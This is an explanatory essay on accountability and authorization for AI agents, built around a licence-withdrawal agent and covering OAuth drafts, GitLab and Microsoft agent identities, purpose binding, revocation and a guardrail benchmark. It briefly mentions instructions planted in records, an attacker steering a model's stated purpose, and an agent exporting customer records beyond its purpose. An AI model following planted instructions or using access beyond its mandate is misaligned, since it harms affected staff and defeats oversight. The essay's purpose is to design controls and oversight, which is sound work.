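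The IETF's status page lists the draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* as expired and archived, last revised in August 2025. It was an individual submission that no working group had adopted.

The actor profile by McGuinness is newer, from 30 April 2026, but its expiry date of 1 November has also passed. It would make the act field more precise. Each actor would need an identifier for the organisation or system that assigned its name, since two companies could both have a "licence-agent". A recommended label could mark the actor as an AI agent. The draft also separates the agent from the application that requested the token, because one registered application may run many agents. Receiving systems would have to set a maximum chain length and reject longer chains.

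*OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) is a companion draft that builds on the profile and addresses dishonest issuers. It dates from July and expires in January 2027. Because only the authorization server signs the token, a compromised server can falsely claim that an agent took part. The draft would have each agent sign a statement confirming that it took part and naming the system where it expected the token to be used. This protects only recipients that require the signatures, because a compromised server could leave them out.

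Other groups are working on overlapping problems. RFC 8693 doesn't specify how to preserve and check a chain across several exchanges, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) defines six ways to do so. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers user consent and the narrowing of authority, using existing mechanisms where possible. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines evidence of consent with longer chains. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, gives guidance on applying existing standards instead of inventing a protocol.

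It isn't clear which of these will last. A company buying an agent product today can reasonably ask for RFC 8693 with the actor field filled in. If a supplier promises to support one of the drafts, the company should ask which version and which other products support it.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code, already identifies both a person and an agent in one token, but its layout differs from that of RFC 8693. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the token belongs to a service account, the machine user that carries out the work, and its scopes include the ID of the person who started the agent.

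When an administrator switches on an automated flow for a project, GitLab creates a service account for it and gives that account the Developer role. Each time someone runs the flow, GitLab applies whichever role is more restrictive, the person's or the service account's. A Maintainer, who outranks a Developer, gets an agent with only Developer powers. The same rule covers projects:

projects the flow can reach = person's projects ∩ service account's projects

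The flow may have access to more projects than people expect. If an administrator has added the service account to a second project that the person can also use, the flow can access that project even if the person has never run the flow there.

ServiceNow's role masking also takes an intersection, but with dynamic user the agent acts under the person's identity, whereas GitLab's agent has its own account. If the licence agent worked like GitLab's, Priya could start it and get her tasks, and the agent's account would be the one that acted. Lena could not use it to withdraw Tomas's licence, because she has no right to create such a task and the intersection would be empty. This avoids both the escalation that an AI user allows and the confusion over who acted.

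GitLab lists the service account as the creator of the individual code changes but makes an exception for the merge request, the proposal to add those changes to the main code. It credits the merge request to the person who started the flow. Rules on financial controls and information security often forbid people to approve their own code for release. If the service account counted as the author, a programmer could have an agent write the code and then approve it as somebody else's work. GitLab considers prompting an AI system to write code equivalent to writing it yourself.

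The same reasoning would apply to Priya. If company policy requires a second person to approve each withdrawal, she should not be the approver for tasks she asked the agent to open, even though the agent's account created them.

GitLab's composite identity applies to flows and agents that run on runners, the machines that execute automated jobs. It doesn't cover Agentic Chat, so customers cannot assume that every AI action in GitLab is tied to two identities.

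### What a valid token proves

Suppose the service platform receives the first token at 10:03 and the token passes every check. The checks show that the company's authorization server issued the token, that nobody has changed it and that it hasn't expired. They also show that the server granted the licence agent authority to read licences and create tasks on Priya's behalf. If the server is uncompromised and well configured, that is good evidence that the agent was allowed to open a task.

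The token is weaker evidence of what Priya did. Under RFC 8693, a server can issue it based on a general policy, without showing her a consent screen. She may also have withdrawn her permission at 10:02, and if the platform checks only the token's signature and expiry, the token would still work until it expired.

The token also doesn't show that Priya wanted Lena's licence withdrawn. She asked for a review of idle licences, and the agent chose Lena's. The same token would accompany all ten tasks, and all would be within the scope task.create, even one based on a misread date or on an instruction someone had planted in a licence record. A narrower scope could rule out other kinds of task, but no scope can determine whether Lena still needs the program.

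To show that Priya wanted a particular task, the company needs evidence about that task. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, has the buyer sign one document with the general instruction and another approving the specific purchase. If the buyer authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the second document itself when the deal exactly meets the conditions in the first, so the buyer may still never have seen the item.

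The licence agent could do the equivalent by showing Priya the ten proposed withdrawals and recording her approval of each before it creates any tasks. That would tie her to Lena's task much more closely than the token does, provided she reads the list. If the agent asked her to confirm hundreds of items, she would probably get used to clicking "approve" without looking.

The nightly run has a more basic problem, because at 02:00 nobody has asked for anything. The agent can present a token in its own name, but it has no requester to put in the subject field. Tomas could configure the system to put Priya there anyway. The signature would be valid, and Lena would wrongly believe that Priya had made the request.

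## Who answers for a task nobody requested

The 02:00 run has no requester, but the software that records it still has to put something where the requester's name would go. Designers have handled this in different ways, so whose name Lena finds in the morning depends on which one they chose.

### What takes the requester's place

One option is to let the agent stand for itself. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes this for transaction tokens, the short-lived signed passes that services inside one company hand along while they deal with a single request. An unattended agent would get its token as follows:

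1. A schedule or an event starts the agent.
2. The agent logs in with its own credentials, because there is no user to log in.
3. It calls a service inside the company, and that service asks a central token service for a transaction token.
4. The token service enters a subject, which for an unattended run is typically the agent itself.
5. It leaves out the actor field if the agent's login named no second party, which is the usual case.

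The subject stays the same for the whole transaction, even if the agent hands work to another agent. The last service in the chain could still see that the licence agent started the transaction, but Priya's name would not be in the standard fields. Raut's proposal lets companies attach further details about the agent, which could include an owner. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, and the May version expired on 23 November 2026.

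GitLab had to make an exception to its composite identity, which ties each agent run to the person who started it. Until version 19.1, in June 2026, every flow trigger needed a person to mention the agent, assign it or make it a reviewer, according to GitLab (2026). A later change, GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, drops the human link when the system or a schedule starts the run. ("SAs" are service accounts.)

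Before each of these runs, GitLab checks that the account is a service account, that it belongs to one group or project rather than the whole installation, that it is active, and that it is a member of the project. None of these checks covers whether a person answers for the account. The run gets a token that lasts an hour, covers only AI workflows and contains no user's ID. GitLab also labels each run as started by a person, the system or a schedule, and nobody can edit the label afterwards, so an auditor can pick out the unattended runs.

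GitLab built the change as an experiment for its own teams, but evidently merged and shipped it. Its list of feature flags, the switches that turn features on and off, includes the matching flag under version 19.3, enabled by default. GitLab's documentation also now says that scheduled automations run "with no human user".

When an agent runs on a schedule instead of being started by a person, its permissions change as well as the record. The service account's role is then the only limit on what the agent can do, so it may be able to do more than when a junior programmer starts it.

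Optimizely, which makes software for managing websites and marketing, takes the opposite approach. According to its *Workflow agent triggers*, an agent's actions appear as the work of whoever created the trigger. If the agent publishes a web page, for example, that person appears as the page's creator. Under this rule, Lena would see Priya's name on her task and have somebody to call. But the record would be false, because Priya was asleep that night and the agent picked the licence.

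### Permission in advance

Priya gave permission for the nightly run when she switched on the trigger, and that permission has applied every night since. This is standing authority, permission granted in advance for an agent to act repeatedly without a new request.

An accountable owner is the named person who must answer for what an agent does, whether or not that person requested the task. Microsoft similarly recommends that each agent account in Entra, its identity service, have a designated party accountable for the agent's actions, access and security. The person who grants an agent standing authority is often also its accountable owner at first, but the two roles can end up with different people when somebody changes jobs or hands over a project.

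Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, keep the two apart in a formal model. They wrote it for agents that trade on blockchains, but the definitions suit a service desk as well. Ownership is a pair, made up of a person and the agent that person is responsible for. Delegation has five parts: the person, the agent, a permission, a start and an end. For the licence agent, the records might be:

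(Priya, licence agent) ∈ Own

(Priya, licence agent, create withdrawal tasks, 1 January 2026, 31 December 2026) ∈ Del

The symbol ∈ means "is in the set". An action is authorised only if the agent's owner has delegated that permission to it, the action falls between the two dates, and nobody has revoked the delegation. If any of these conditions fails, the system should refuse the action.

In this model, delegation always has an end date but ownership does not. Priya would still answer for the agent in January 2027, but the agent could not open another task until she renewed its authority. In many real schedules, the delegation never expires. The ServiceNow trigger fires each night until someone turns it off, and nobody has to reapprove it.

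Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, gives a hypothetical example of the danger. A company in a hurry lets a purchasing agent use an existing service account with broad permissions and names no sponsor. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders outside company policy, renewed contracts at old prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw would give each agent a named sponsor and a bounded mandate, and tie revocation to both. The agent would then lose its authority if the sponsor left or the mandate ended. (The mandate's limits depend on the agent's business purpose.)

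### Five possible owners

The trigger's author, whom Optimizely credits, is the obvious candidate to answer for the task. Priya decided that the agent would run and how often, and software can record her name automatically. But a trigger's author may be an administrator who set it up at someone else's request and has no view on who needs which program.

Tomas, who built the agent, can explain its instructions and fix them. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra for AI agents, he would probably be an "owner", a technical administrator who manages settings and credentials. Microsoft makes owners optional and allows another program's account to be one, so the role does not guarantee that a human is accountable.

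A third possibility is the person whose record triggered the agent. According to ServiceNow's documentation from March 2026, builders could set the user for a triggered run from a field on the record. An employee whose report of a broken laptop starts an agent wanted something done and is close to being the requester. But Lena, whose name is on the idle licence, would be answering for a task directed against her.

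The owner of the business process decides whether the company should reclaim licences at all. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the "sponsor", a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it, and who needs no technical skill. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor when somebody creates an agent identity (the agent's account) or a blueprint (the template for such accounts).

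A sponsor's name in the system doesn't prove that anyone chose the right person. If Tomas creates the agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft makes him the sponsor by default, unless he holds one of the administrator roles for agents. Simform, a software consultancy, points out that accountability therefore "lands wherever creation happens". A company that relies on this default could end up with its developers as the sponsors of all its agents.

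Finally, the team that receives the task answers for how it carries out the withdrawal. For example, a technician who sees that Lena used the program yesterday should stop and ask. But the team didn't decide to start the agent and has no power to turn it off, so it is a poor choice to answer for the task's existence.

Priya wrote the trigger and also owns the process, so her case doesn't show how those two rules differ. The table shows who would be accountable under each rule in four harder cases.

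| Rule | Priya leaves | Twelve departments share the agent | A supplier's email fires the trigger | The licence agent creates a second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger's author | Priya, who has gone | Whoever set up each trigger | Whoever set up the email trigger | Possibly the licence agent |
| Agent's builder | Tomas | Tomas, for all twelve | Tomas | The licence agent |
| Person on the record or email | Lena | Each licence's user | The supplier | Whoever is on the record |
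| Owner of the process | Priya's successor | A different manager in each department | Priya | Priya, if the work is still hers |
| Assigned team | The support team | The support team | The support team | The support team |

### When Priya leaves

An automation that depends on one person's login may stop working when that person leaves. According to a proposal on GitLab's issue tracker, most automations needed an access token from a user account, and when an employee left, the tokens stopped working and the automations broke. Customers responded by creating extra user accounts for their programs, which was expensive.

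Service accounts solve that problem. GitLab's *Service accounts* describes them as common where credentials must keep working when a team changes, and Ona, another software company, advises using them for automations that should keep running after any single team member leaves. The agent then keeps working after Priya has gone, but it could also open tasks for months with nobody answering for them, so the company has to replace the owner separately.

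Microsoft has a way to transfer sponsorship when a sponsor leaves, but its documentation is inconsistent about how it works. Its guidance on choosing sponsors says that sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager. Its setup instructions instead list the transfer as a task that an administrator can include in a workflow for people who leave or change jobs, along with tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors. Simform noticed the conflict and concluded that the transfer happens only through the workflow, and only if the departing employee's account lists a manager.

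Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows, a departing sponsor's agents transfer without the new sponsor being told. Whichever account is right, a company that has set nothing up is left with agents that have no sponsor, or one who doesn't know it. An administrator should add both the transfer and the email to the workflow, then try it on a test account before relying on it.

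The model by Ramil and colleagues is stricter. Suppose Omar takes over Priya's job and the company makes him the agent's owner. Priya's delegation no longer counts because she no longer owns the agent, and Omar hasn't delegated anything yet, so the nightly run stops until he grants the authority.

This is a good result for the licence agent, because idle licences can wait a week and Omar has to look at the agent before it acts in his name. But an agent that opens incidents for failing servers shouldn't stop because of a personnel change. The manager should become its temporary owner at once, and the new owner must confirm or end its authority by a set date.

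The process owner should be accountable in this case because that rule leads to Omar without anyone editing the trigger. The trigger's author would still be Priya. Tomas would still be there, but he has no reason to know whether the company's licence policy has changed.

### Turning the agent off

Whoever answers for an agent needs to be able to stop it. Microsoft gives sponsors this power but not technical control of the agent. They can disable an agent's identity or delete it, though others can restore it, and in a security incident they may decide whether the agent's behaviour was expected. Managers in Microsoft's model, despite their more senior-sounding title, can neither disable nor delete the identity.

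Sponsors can disable an agent but cannot turn it back on. If a sponsor disables one by mistake, an owner or administrator has to restore it. Microsoft's documentation used to suggest that sponsors could do this themselves, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the documentation, records a correction in September. The restriction is sensible for Priya, who can stop a bad run at once and then needs Tomas to check the agent before it starts again.

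Standing authority can also end without anyone deciding to end it. GitLab's *Adds flow schedule execution* turns a schedule off after three failed runs in a row and sends an email. Blocking the service account or removing it from the project has a similar effect, because the next run fails GitLab's checks. These rules stop an agent whose runs fail, but they would not stop one that keeps running successfully after its owner has left.

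Revoking an agent's authority doesn't undo what it has already started. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that delayed operations may still run after their approvals are no longer valid. If Priya disables the agent at 08:00, ten withdrawal tasks are still in the support queue, and a technician may remove Lena's program at 09:00. Whoever stops an agent should therefore also put its open tasks on hold.

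Revoking an agent's authority can also race with the agent's actions. In the blockchain system that Ramil and colleagues describe, an action counts from when the shared ledger finalises it, not when somebody sends it. If a revocation and an action are both waiting, their model doesn't determine which comes first. A company that revokes an agent's authority should check for tasks created in the minutes before and after the revocation.

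### Twelve departments

Suppose the agent saves so much money that twelve departments adopt it. Staff in the design department open some programs only once a year, for the annual report, so a licence that looks abandoned in March is essential in November. The head of design can be expected to know this, but Priya can't, so the head of design should answer for whether the agent applies the right rule in that department.

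The simplest setup gives the agent one account and lists all twelve managers as sponsors. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors per identity, of which at most five can be groups. But any one of the twelve managers could disable the agent for everybody, and none of them could turn it back on. It would also be unclear which manager should take Lena's call.

A better arrangement is one blueprint and twelve agent identities, each with its own sponsor. The username on a task would then identify one department. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, an administrator can see all the identities made from a blueprint, and the security company Semperis notes that disabling the blueprint disables them all. The head of design could switch off the department's agent without affecting the other eleven, and the company could still stop all twelve at once.

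Responsibility would divide the same way. If the agent follows a 90-day rule that was wrong for design, the head of design answers for it. If it misreads dates in all twelve departments, the blueprint's sponsor answers for it and Tomas has to fix the fault. Twelve accounts mean more administration, so a small company may prefer a shared account with a field on each task naming the department's owner. That is acceptable if the software fills in the field from the licence record, because someone would have to check a name chosen by the language model.

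### An email from outside

Suppose a software supplier replies to an email from the company, saying that a product will shut down at the end of the month. The reply activates an email trigger, and the agent opens tasks to withdraw the product from everyone who uses it. The supplier's employee who sent the reply set off the agent's run but never asked for the tasks, and has no duty to the company's staff. The email might also be mistaken or come from an attacker.

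Zhou and Zhang note that information an agent encounters during its work can influence its decisions without giving it any authority. The supplier's email is evidence about the product, but the agent's permission to open tasks comes from whoever in the company decided that outside mail could trigger the agent.

That decision belongs to the process owner, so Priya answers for the tasks. The trigger's author matters more here than in the other cases because the trigger's filters determine which outsiders can start the agent. Optimizely's email triggers require filters on the sender's address and allow filters on the subject line. If an administrator had set the sender filter to admit any address, that administrator should explain the setting, and Priya should explain why nobody checked it.

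The task should still show the supplier's address, labelled as the source of the information. Without it, Lena would not know whom Priya had believed. If the address went into the requester field, Lena might think an outside company could order changes to her laptop.

### An agent that creates another

An agent can create other agents if someone gives it a tool to do so. Suppose the licence agent creates a refund agent to claim money back from suppliers. Naming the trigger's author or the agent's builder no longer reliably identifies a person, because both may be programs. If Lena traced the names back, she would go from one agent to another.

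Under Microsoft's rules, a program's account can own an agent, but only people and groups can sponsor one. An application that creates an agent with no user present has to name a sponsor. In the model by Ramil and colleagues, only a human can own an agent, so one agent cannot own another.

These rules guarantee that a human is named, but the licence agent would have to supply the name. It would probably copy Priya's from its own account, and she might find out months later that she was the sponsor of a refund agent that writes to suppliers about money. Inheriting the owner is still the best default, because Priya is responsible for the agent that created the refund agent. The company should tell her straight away and let the refund agent's authority lapse within days unless she agrees to sponsor it. The refund agent should also start with only permissions that the licence agent already has.

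Revocation gets harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the licence agent and a room-booking agent both use the same ticket agent to write their tasks:

- Priya → licence agent → ticket agent
- Jonas, who manages the building → room agent → ticket agent

Priya's authority for the licence agent now ends. If the company cancels everything downstream of it, Jonas loses his ticket agent because of a decision about software licences. If it cancels only the link between Priya and the licence agent, helpers that nobody else uses may keep running with no person accountable for them.

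Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called VERA that handles both problems. It treats delegation as a network of links between people and agents, and lets a company revoke a single link. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. The ticket agent would keep working because the chain from Jonas would still be valid. If he later withdrew his authority too, the agent would lose access.

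The rule requires the second chain to be independent of the first. If the room agent had received its authority from the licence agent, the second chain would also run through Priya and should fail with the first. An agent that keeps its access also shouldn't automatically keep every permission. The ticket agent's right to open licence tasks came only from Priya, so a company that adopted such a scheme should make sure that right ends when her link does. From then on, Jonas alone answers for what the ticket agent does.

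### A role or a named person

The process owner is the best accountable owner in all four cases, though the trigger's author and the builder answer for their own mistakes. A company could record the process owner by name ("Priya") or by role ("software asset manager").

A role remains when the person holding it goes on holiday, is promoted or resigns. If the agent's owner is listed as the software asset manager, Omar takes over the day he starts that job, and no administrator has to find every agent that had Priya's name on it. GitLab's *Guidelines for automation and access tokens* similarly lets the company's own engineers request a service account that a specific team owns. Microsoft accepts some groups as sponsors, including dynamic groups, whose members the system selects by attributes such as job title.

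The argument for an individual is that people answer questions and job titles don't. Every member of a sponsoring group gets a sponsor's rights, so in a group of fifteen each may assume that another has looked at the agent. Bradshaw's sponsor is a named person who has accepted the risk, and nobody can accept a risk on behalf of a department without somebody in it knowing. (Whether it is fair to blame that person is a separate matter, which depends on what the person could see and control.)

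The company can have both if it stores the role on the agent and looks up who holds it each time the agent creates a task. Lena's December task would show "Accountable owner: software asset manager (Priya)", and a task created the following March would show Omar. The December task would keep Priya's name as a record of who held the role that night. Lena could still take her complaint to Omar, because the duty to correct the mistake passed to him with the job.

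Only one person should hold the role at a time, with a deputy for absences. The system should look up who holds the role before the agent starts. If the post is vacant at 02:00, nobody would be accountable for the tasks, so the agent can leave the licences as they are until somebody fills it.

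## Tying a task to a business purpose

Lena can call Priya, the task's accountable owner, but she can't tell from Priya's name and job title why the company wants the licence back. The approved reason for the work is the task's business purpose. It may be a project, a policy, a contract or a parent ticket (an earlier task that this one helps to complete).

Suppose that in January the finance director approved a project to cut spending on unused software by the end of the year. Priya switched on the nightly review as part of that project.

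### What counts as a purpose

| | In Lena's case |
|---|---|
| Requester | Nobody |
| Accountable owner | Priya, as software asset manager |
| Business purpose | The licence savings project, approved by the finance director until 31 December |
| Agent's instructions | "Open a withdrawal task for any licence unused for 90 days" |
| Model's justification | "This licence has been idle since August and can be reclaimed" |

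Priya could request the same task to save money or to prepare for a supplier's audit, so knowing that she requested it doesn't establish its purpose. The agent's instructions don't establish it either, because they explain how to do the work and could stay the same even if the reason changed.

The model writes its justification after deciding to open the task. This justification is the easiest to mistake for a purpose because it appears in the task's description and reads like a reason. The sentence about August may be true even if the company no longer wants to reclaim licences.

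People approve purposes in advance and in general terms, so a purpose can support a task that nobody requested. The finance director has never heard of Lena's licence, but the decision to reclaim idle licences covers it. Similarly, a maintenance contract covers a lift inspection that no tenant asked for.

The purpose still needs a person who approved it, because anyone, including a program, can type "cost saving" into a field. The project counts as a purpose because somebody with authority over the software budget decided on it and can end it. *Client Context and ID-JAG for Mission-Bound OAuth*, a blog post on agent authorization, similarly argues that a program which merely asserts a purpose is claiming authority for a user "who was never in the room".

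The post's solution is to record the purpose when the user logs in, while they are present and can read what they are approving. The record has a fixed category, such as "schedule a meeting", and separate fields for the details of the case. Software can then apply rules to the category without interpreting prose. Recording the purpose at login works only for tasks that a person starts. For the nightly run, the nearest equivalent to logging in is Priya switching on the trigger.

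### From a link to a permission

The simplest way to record a task's purpose is with a link. ServiceNow's Task table has a Parent field for linking one task to another, and a company can add a field that points to a project or contract. Lena could open the project from her task and see who approved it. If the project ended, Priya could list every open task that belonged to it. The link doesn't stop anything, though, unless the company also sets up a rule that uses it.

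An expiry date eventually stops the work. It suits a purpose with a known end, such as a contract that runs until June, but it doesn't account for a decision to end the work early.

A stronger design makes the permission valid only for the purpose. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes such a system. Each item of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones, and each request states a purpose. Purposes form a tree, so approval for a general purpose covers the narrower ones beneath it. The database releases the data only if the stated purpose falls under an allowed one and doesn't conflict with a prohibited one.

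The licence agent reads a record of when Lena last opened her program. The company might allow use of that record for asset management, which covers licence reviews, but prohibit it for staff appraisals. Then an agent that ranked employees by how busy they seemed could not read the record, even if its account had the same reading role as the licence agent's.

The requester states the purpose and might lie, so Byun and colleagues have the system check whether the user's role and circumstances entitle them to claim that purpose. An agent's account could be entitled to claim only "licence review".

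Mukhija and Gupta apply the idea to agents in *Beyond Human Identity* (2026), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In one of their examples, an agent registered for billing disputes starts exporting customer records for what looks like market analysis. Its permissions are valid, but the work is unrelated to its registered purpose. They propose recording the purpose in the company's register of agents and including it in every access request, because the software that decides on a request can only enforce a purpose it receives. The article reports no test of this proposal.

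### Approving a task once

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, proposes a way to tie access tokens to an approved piece of work, which the draft calls a Mission. For the licence agent, the request for approval might look like this:

```json
{
  "goal": "Review idle licences and open withdrawal tasks.",
  "resources": ["https://service-platform.example"],
  "constraints": ["Only licences idle for 90 days or more"],
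  "purpose": "urn:company:project:licence-savings",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The process has five steps:

1. The agent sends this description to the authorization server, which treats it as untrusted.
2. The server works out which permissions the work needs, here reading licences and creating withdrawal tasks.
3. Priya logs in and approves those permissions. The server must show her the permissions themselves, not just the goal, and must keep them visually distinct from any text the agent supplied.
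4. The server stores the Mission, with a hash of the description and another of the permissions, so that an auditor can detect later changes.
5. Whenever the agent wants a token, the server checks that the Mission is still active. It refuses if somebody has revoked the Mission or the expiry date has passed.

Priya can revoke the Mission without holding any of its tokens, and so can an administrator or the person the work is for. As in an ordinary token exchange, tokens already issued keep working until they expire, unless the receiving system checks the Mission's state with the server each time.

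McGuinness forbids servers from using the purpose field to grant, widen or withhold authority, and keeps it for disclosure and audit. The server enforces the state of the Mission and the list of permissions. The draft leaves a separate layer, which checks individual actions, to judge whether a given withdrawal serves the savings project.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft that expires in January 2027. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a related design in which an authority approves the agent's plan and then checks every later authorization against it. That draft expired in October.

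### Delegation and scope in one rule

A Mission controls whether the agent can get a token. Ibrahim and Li, two researchers at Huawei, instead check the agent's authority each time it tries to use something. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), they store the authority as a set of relations between people, agents and resources. For the licence agent, the relations might be:

- Priya may create tasks in the withdrawal queue.
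- Priya has delegated to the licence agent until 31 December.
- Tonight's session belongs to the licence agent.
- Tonight's session is in the scope "licence savings project".
- The withdrawal queue is in the same scope.

A session is one live run of an agent, and a scope is the organisational setting in which it may work, such as a department or a project. The agent may act only if it passes two tests at once:

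agents allowed = agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by a permitted human

The delegation can pass through several agents, but the chain must start with a person who has the permission. If Priya lost her permission to create withdrawal tasks, the agent would lose it too. An agent that had Priya's delegation but was working in another project would fail the scope test.

Ibrahim and Li designed the rule to be added to a company's existing permissions. They prove that adding it doesn't change what people may do, and that every action it allows an agent to take has a permitted human, a valid chain and a matching session behind it. They assume that the stored relations are correct. If Tomas puts the session in the wrong scope, the system will still enforce that scope.

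The breadth of a scope also matters, because a session in a parent scope counts in the scopes beneath it. If Tomas put the nightly session in "IT department" for convenience, the agent could work in every project under that department, even if he removed the session from the savings project.

The extra checks are fast enough for this kind of work. The researchers tested the rule on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case, at most about a third longer than without agents. The average time more than doubled in the largest cases because a minority of checks were much slower. Even so, the delay would hardly matter for a nightly run that opens ten tasks.

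### The agentic_ctx field

Another option is to send the purpose with the request. Raut's proposal for transaction tokens, which services inside a company pass to one another, includes a field called agentic_ctx. In the April 2026 version, this field could hold the agent's type, its allowed actions and a text "intent", such as "enumerate and validate production search services before Q4 traffic spike". The token also had a separate purpose code, such as "trade.stocks".

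Later services in the chain could use the intent in broad access rules. But Raut defined it as the purpose "from the agent's perspective", which is a weak basis for granting permission. A valid signature doesn't make the text true, and if the model wrote the text, an attacker who manipulated the model could choose the purpose.

The October 2026 version, which runs until May 2027, has no intent line. The field now records which agent started the chain, which agent is acting, and how many hand-offs took place between them. A service that needs to know more about an agent looks it up in a company directory, where the information is current. Raut also bars services from basing access on session numbers reported by the agent's own software, and requires companies to keep token requests out of the model's reach.

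These changes make the field more trustworthy but less informative. The new token shows that the licence agent started the work, but a service that receives it has to get information about the savings project from another source.

### The finance director cancels the project

At noon on a Tuesday, the finance director cancels the licence savings project, perhaps because staff have complained or the supplier has offered a flat price that makes individual licences free. Nobody tells Priya or Tomas. The agent's account still has its two roles, the trigger is still on, and Priya's delegation lasts until 31 December. Mukhija and Gupta describe the same problem with an agent that buys cloud services. Its request is legitimate at 9:00, but by 11:30 the project may have ended while the approval is "still technically valid".

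| Design | What happens at 02:00 |
|---|---|
| Roles and a trigger, with no purpose recorded | The agent opens ten tasks |
| Tasks linked to the project, but no rule reads the link | The agent opens ten tasks that point to a cancelled project |
| Permission that expires on 31 December | The agent opens ten tasks |
| Transaction token with an intent line | The agent opens ten tasks, unless a service compares the intent with the project's state |
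| Mission that nobody revokes | The agent opens ten tasks |
| Mission revoked at noon | The server refuses a token, so the agent can't start work |
| Delegation and scope, with Priya's delegation removed | The first check fails |
| Rule that reads the project's state before each new task | The platform refuses every task |

Short-lived tokens don't help on their own. The agent's last token from Tuesday morning expired long ago, but at 02:00 it simply gets another.

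Revoking the Mission works if somebody remembers to do it. The finance director who closes the project in a planning system may not know that an agent depends on it. A company could have the planning system revoke the Mission automatically, but then someone must build that connection and notice if it breaks.

In Ibrahim and Li's framework, removing a scheduled agent's Tuesday session from the project's scope has no effect on Wednesday, because the nightly run starts a new session. Either somebody has to remove the delegation, or the software that adds new sessions to the scope has to check first that the project is still open. The framework also allows conditions on the link between a session and a scope, so Tomas could make the link valid only while the project is open.

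For the licence agent, the best choice is a rule that checks the project's state at the time of the action. In ServiceNow, a business rule that runs just before a task is inserted could check the linked project and block the task if the project is closed. This works even if everyone has forgotten about the agent, and the result doesn't depend on the model. The rule should run at the start and again for each task, in case someone cancels the project while the agent is partway through its list.

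The rule should cover cases where the project's state can't be read. As with a change of owner, the licence agent should stop, while an agent that reports failing servers should carry on and alert someone.

Stopping the whole agent could also end work that the company still needs, such as a monthly forecast of licence renewals for the purchasing team. Bhakti Pitre of ServiceNow argued in an interview for *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026) that a kill switch "is not just a button", and that a company should know which business processes depend on an agent before intervening. According to Pitre, ServiceNow can map those dependencies. If the agent had a separate permission for each purpose, the company could end the withdrawals and keep the forecast.

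Sometimes there is another good reason for the task. For example, the company's contract may limit it to 500 users of Lena's program when it has 510, so withdrawing idle licences would still make sense after the savings project ends. But the agent shouldn't find that contract and switch the task's link to it on its own, because it could probably find a reason for almost any task. Priya should approve the new purpose, and the rule should block tasks until she does.

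### When earlier steps make a routine task wrong

A fixed rule can look up a project's state because it is a single fact. Other problems depend on what happened earlier in the work. For example, opening a withdrawal task for Lena is routine, but it breaks policy if the head of design exempted the department's licences on Monday, even though the task looks the same in both cases.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic checks catch violations of this type. It uses pairs of office workflows that end in the same action, but one is harmless and the other breaches policy because of something that happened earlier. The cause might be a missing approval, restricted material that had entered a document, the destination of a message, or drift from the original goal. The main set has 100 such violations and, for comparison, 24 that are more obvious.

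A checker that saw only the final action and the policy caught 9% of the 100 violations. A second checker received the earlier steps and records such as approvals, worked out the current state of the workflow from them, and then judged the action. It caught 96%. Both used GPT-4o-mini, and the gap was similar with four other models.

A rule-based guardrail that read the earlier steps without working out the state left 92% of these violations in place. GuardAgent, the best of the existing guardrails tested, left 39%. One rule that inspected each step separately missed all of them. Only 10% of workflows under that rule had an outcome that visibly broke policy, so a company that looked only at outcomes would have thought the rule worked well.

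The 9% partly reflects how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a violation in the main set only if no single action revealed it, so the figure doesn't show how often action-level checks fail in ordinary work. The harmless twins make the 96% more convincing, because a checker that flagged everything would have failed on them. GPT-4o-mini allowed 94% of the twins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more violations but allowed only 82% of the twins. At that rate, nearly two in ten proper licence tasks would wait for someone to release them.

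Cong and colleagues also audited a marketing agent in use at an online retailer for four weeks. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of its workflows had outcomes that broke policy. Yet the residual risk, their measure of how often risky work still contains an unresolved violation, was 0.61. In one case the agent was about to copy a draft campaign containing internal pricing to an outside platform. This evidence comes from a single company, but it concerns real work rather than test cases.

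The audit added a median of 0.43 seconds and about $0.0028 per action. A similar check on ten licence tasks a night would cost about three cents, which is affordable. It should run after the fixed rule on the project's state, because a language model can misjudge a case and a simple lookup is easier to verify. Neither check can use unrecorded facts, so if the head of design granted the exemption only verbally, both would let Lena's task through.

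### Empty and invented purposes

People who have to fill in a purpose field tend to write whatever lets them submit the form. After a few months, half of the company's tasks might list "operational efficiency" as their purpose. An agent would fill in the field even more readily, and its entries would be more plausible.

The model should not choose a task's purpose, because it may invent one. Tomas can store the project's number in the agent's configuration, and ordinary software can copy it to each task. If the agent serves several projects, the software can select one based on the trigger that started the run. The model can still write a justification in the description, which may help readers work out what went wrong, but no permission should depend on it. McGuinness's rule that the purpose field grants nothing is sound in this respect, because it prevents a persuasive label from giving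 the agent extra power.

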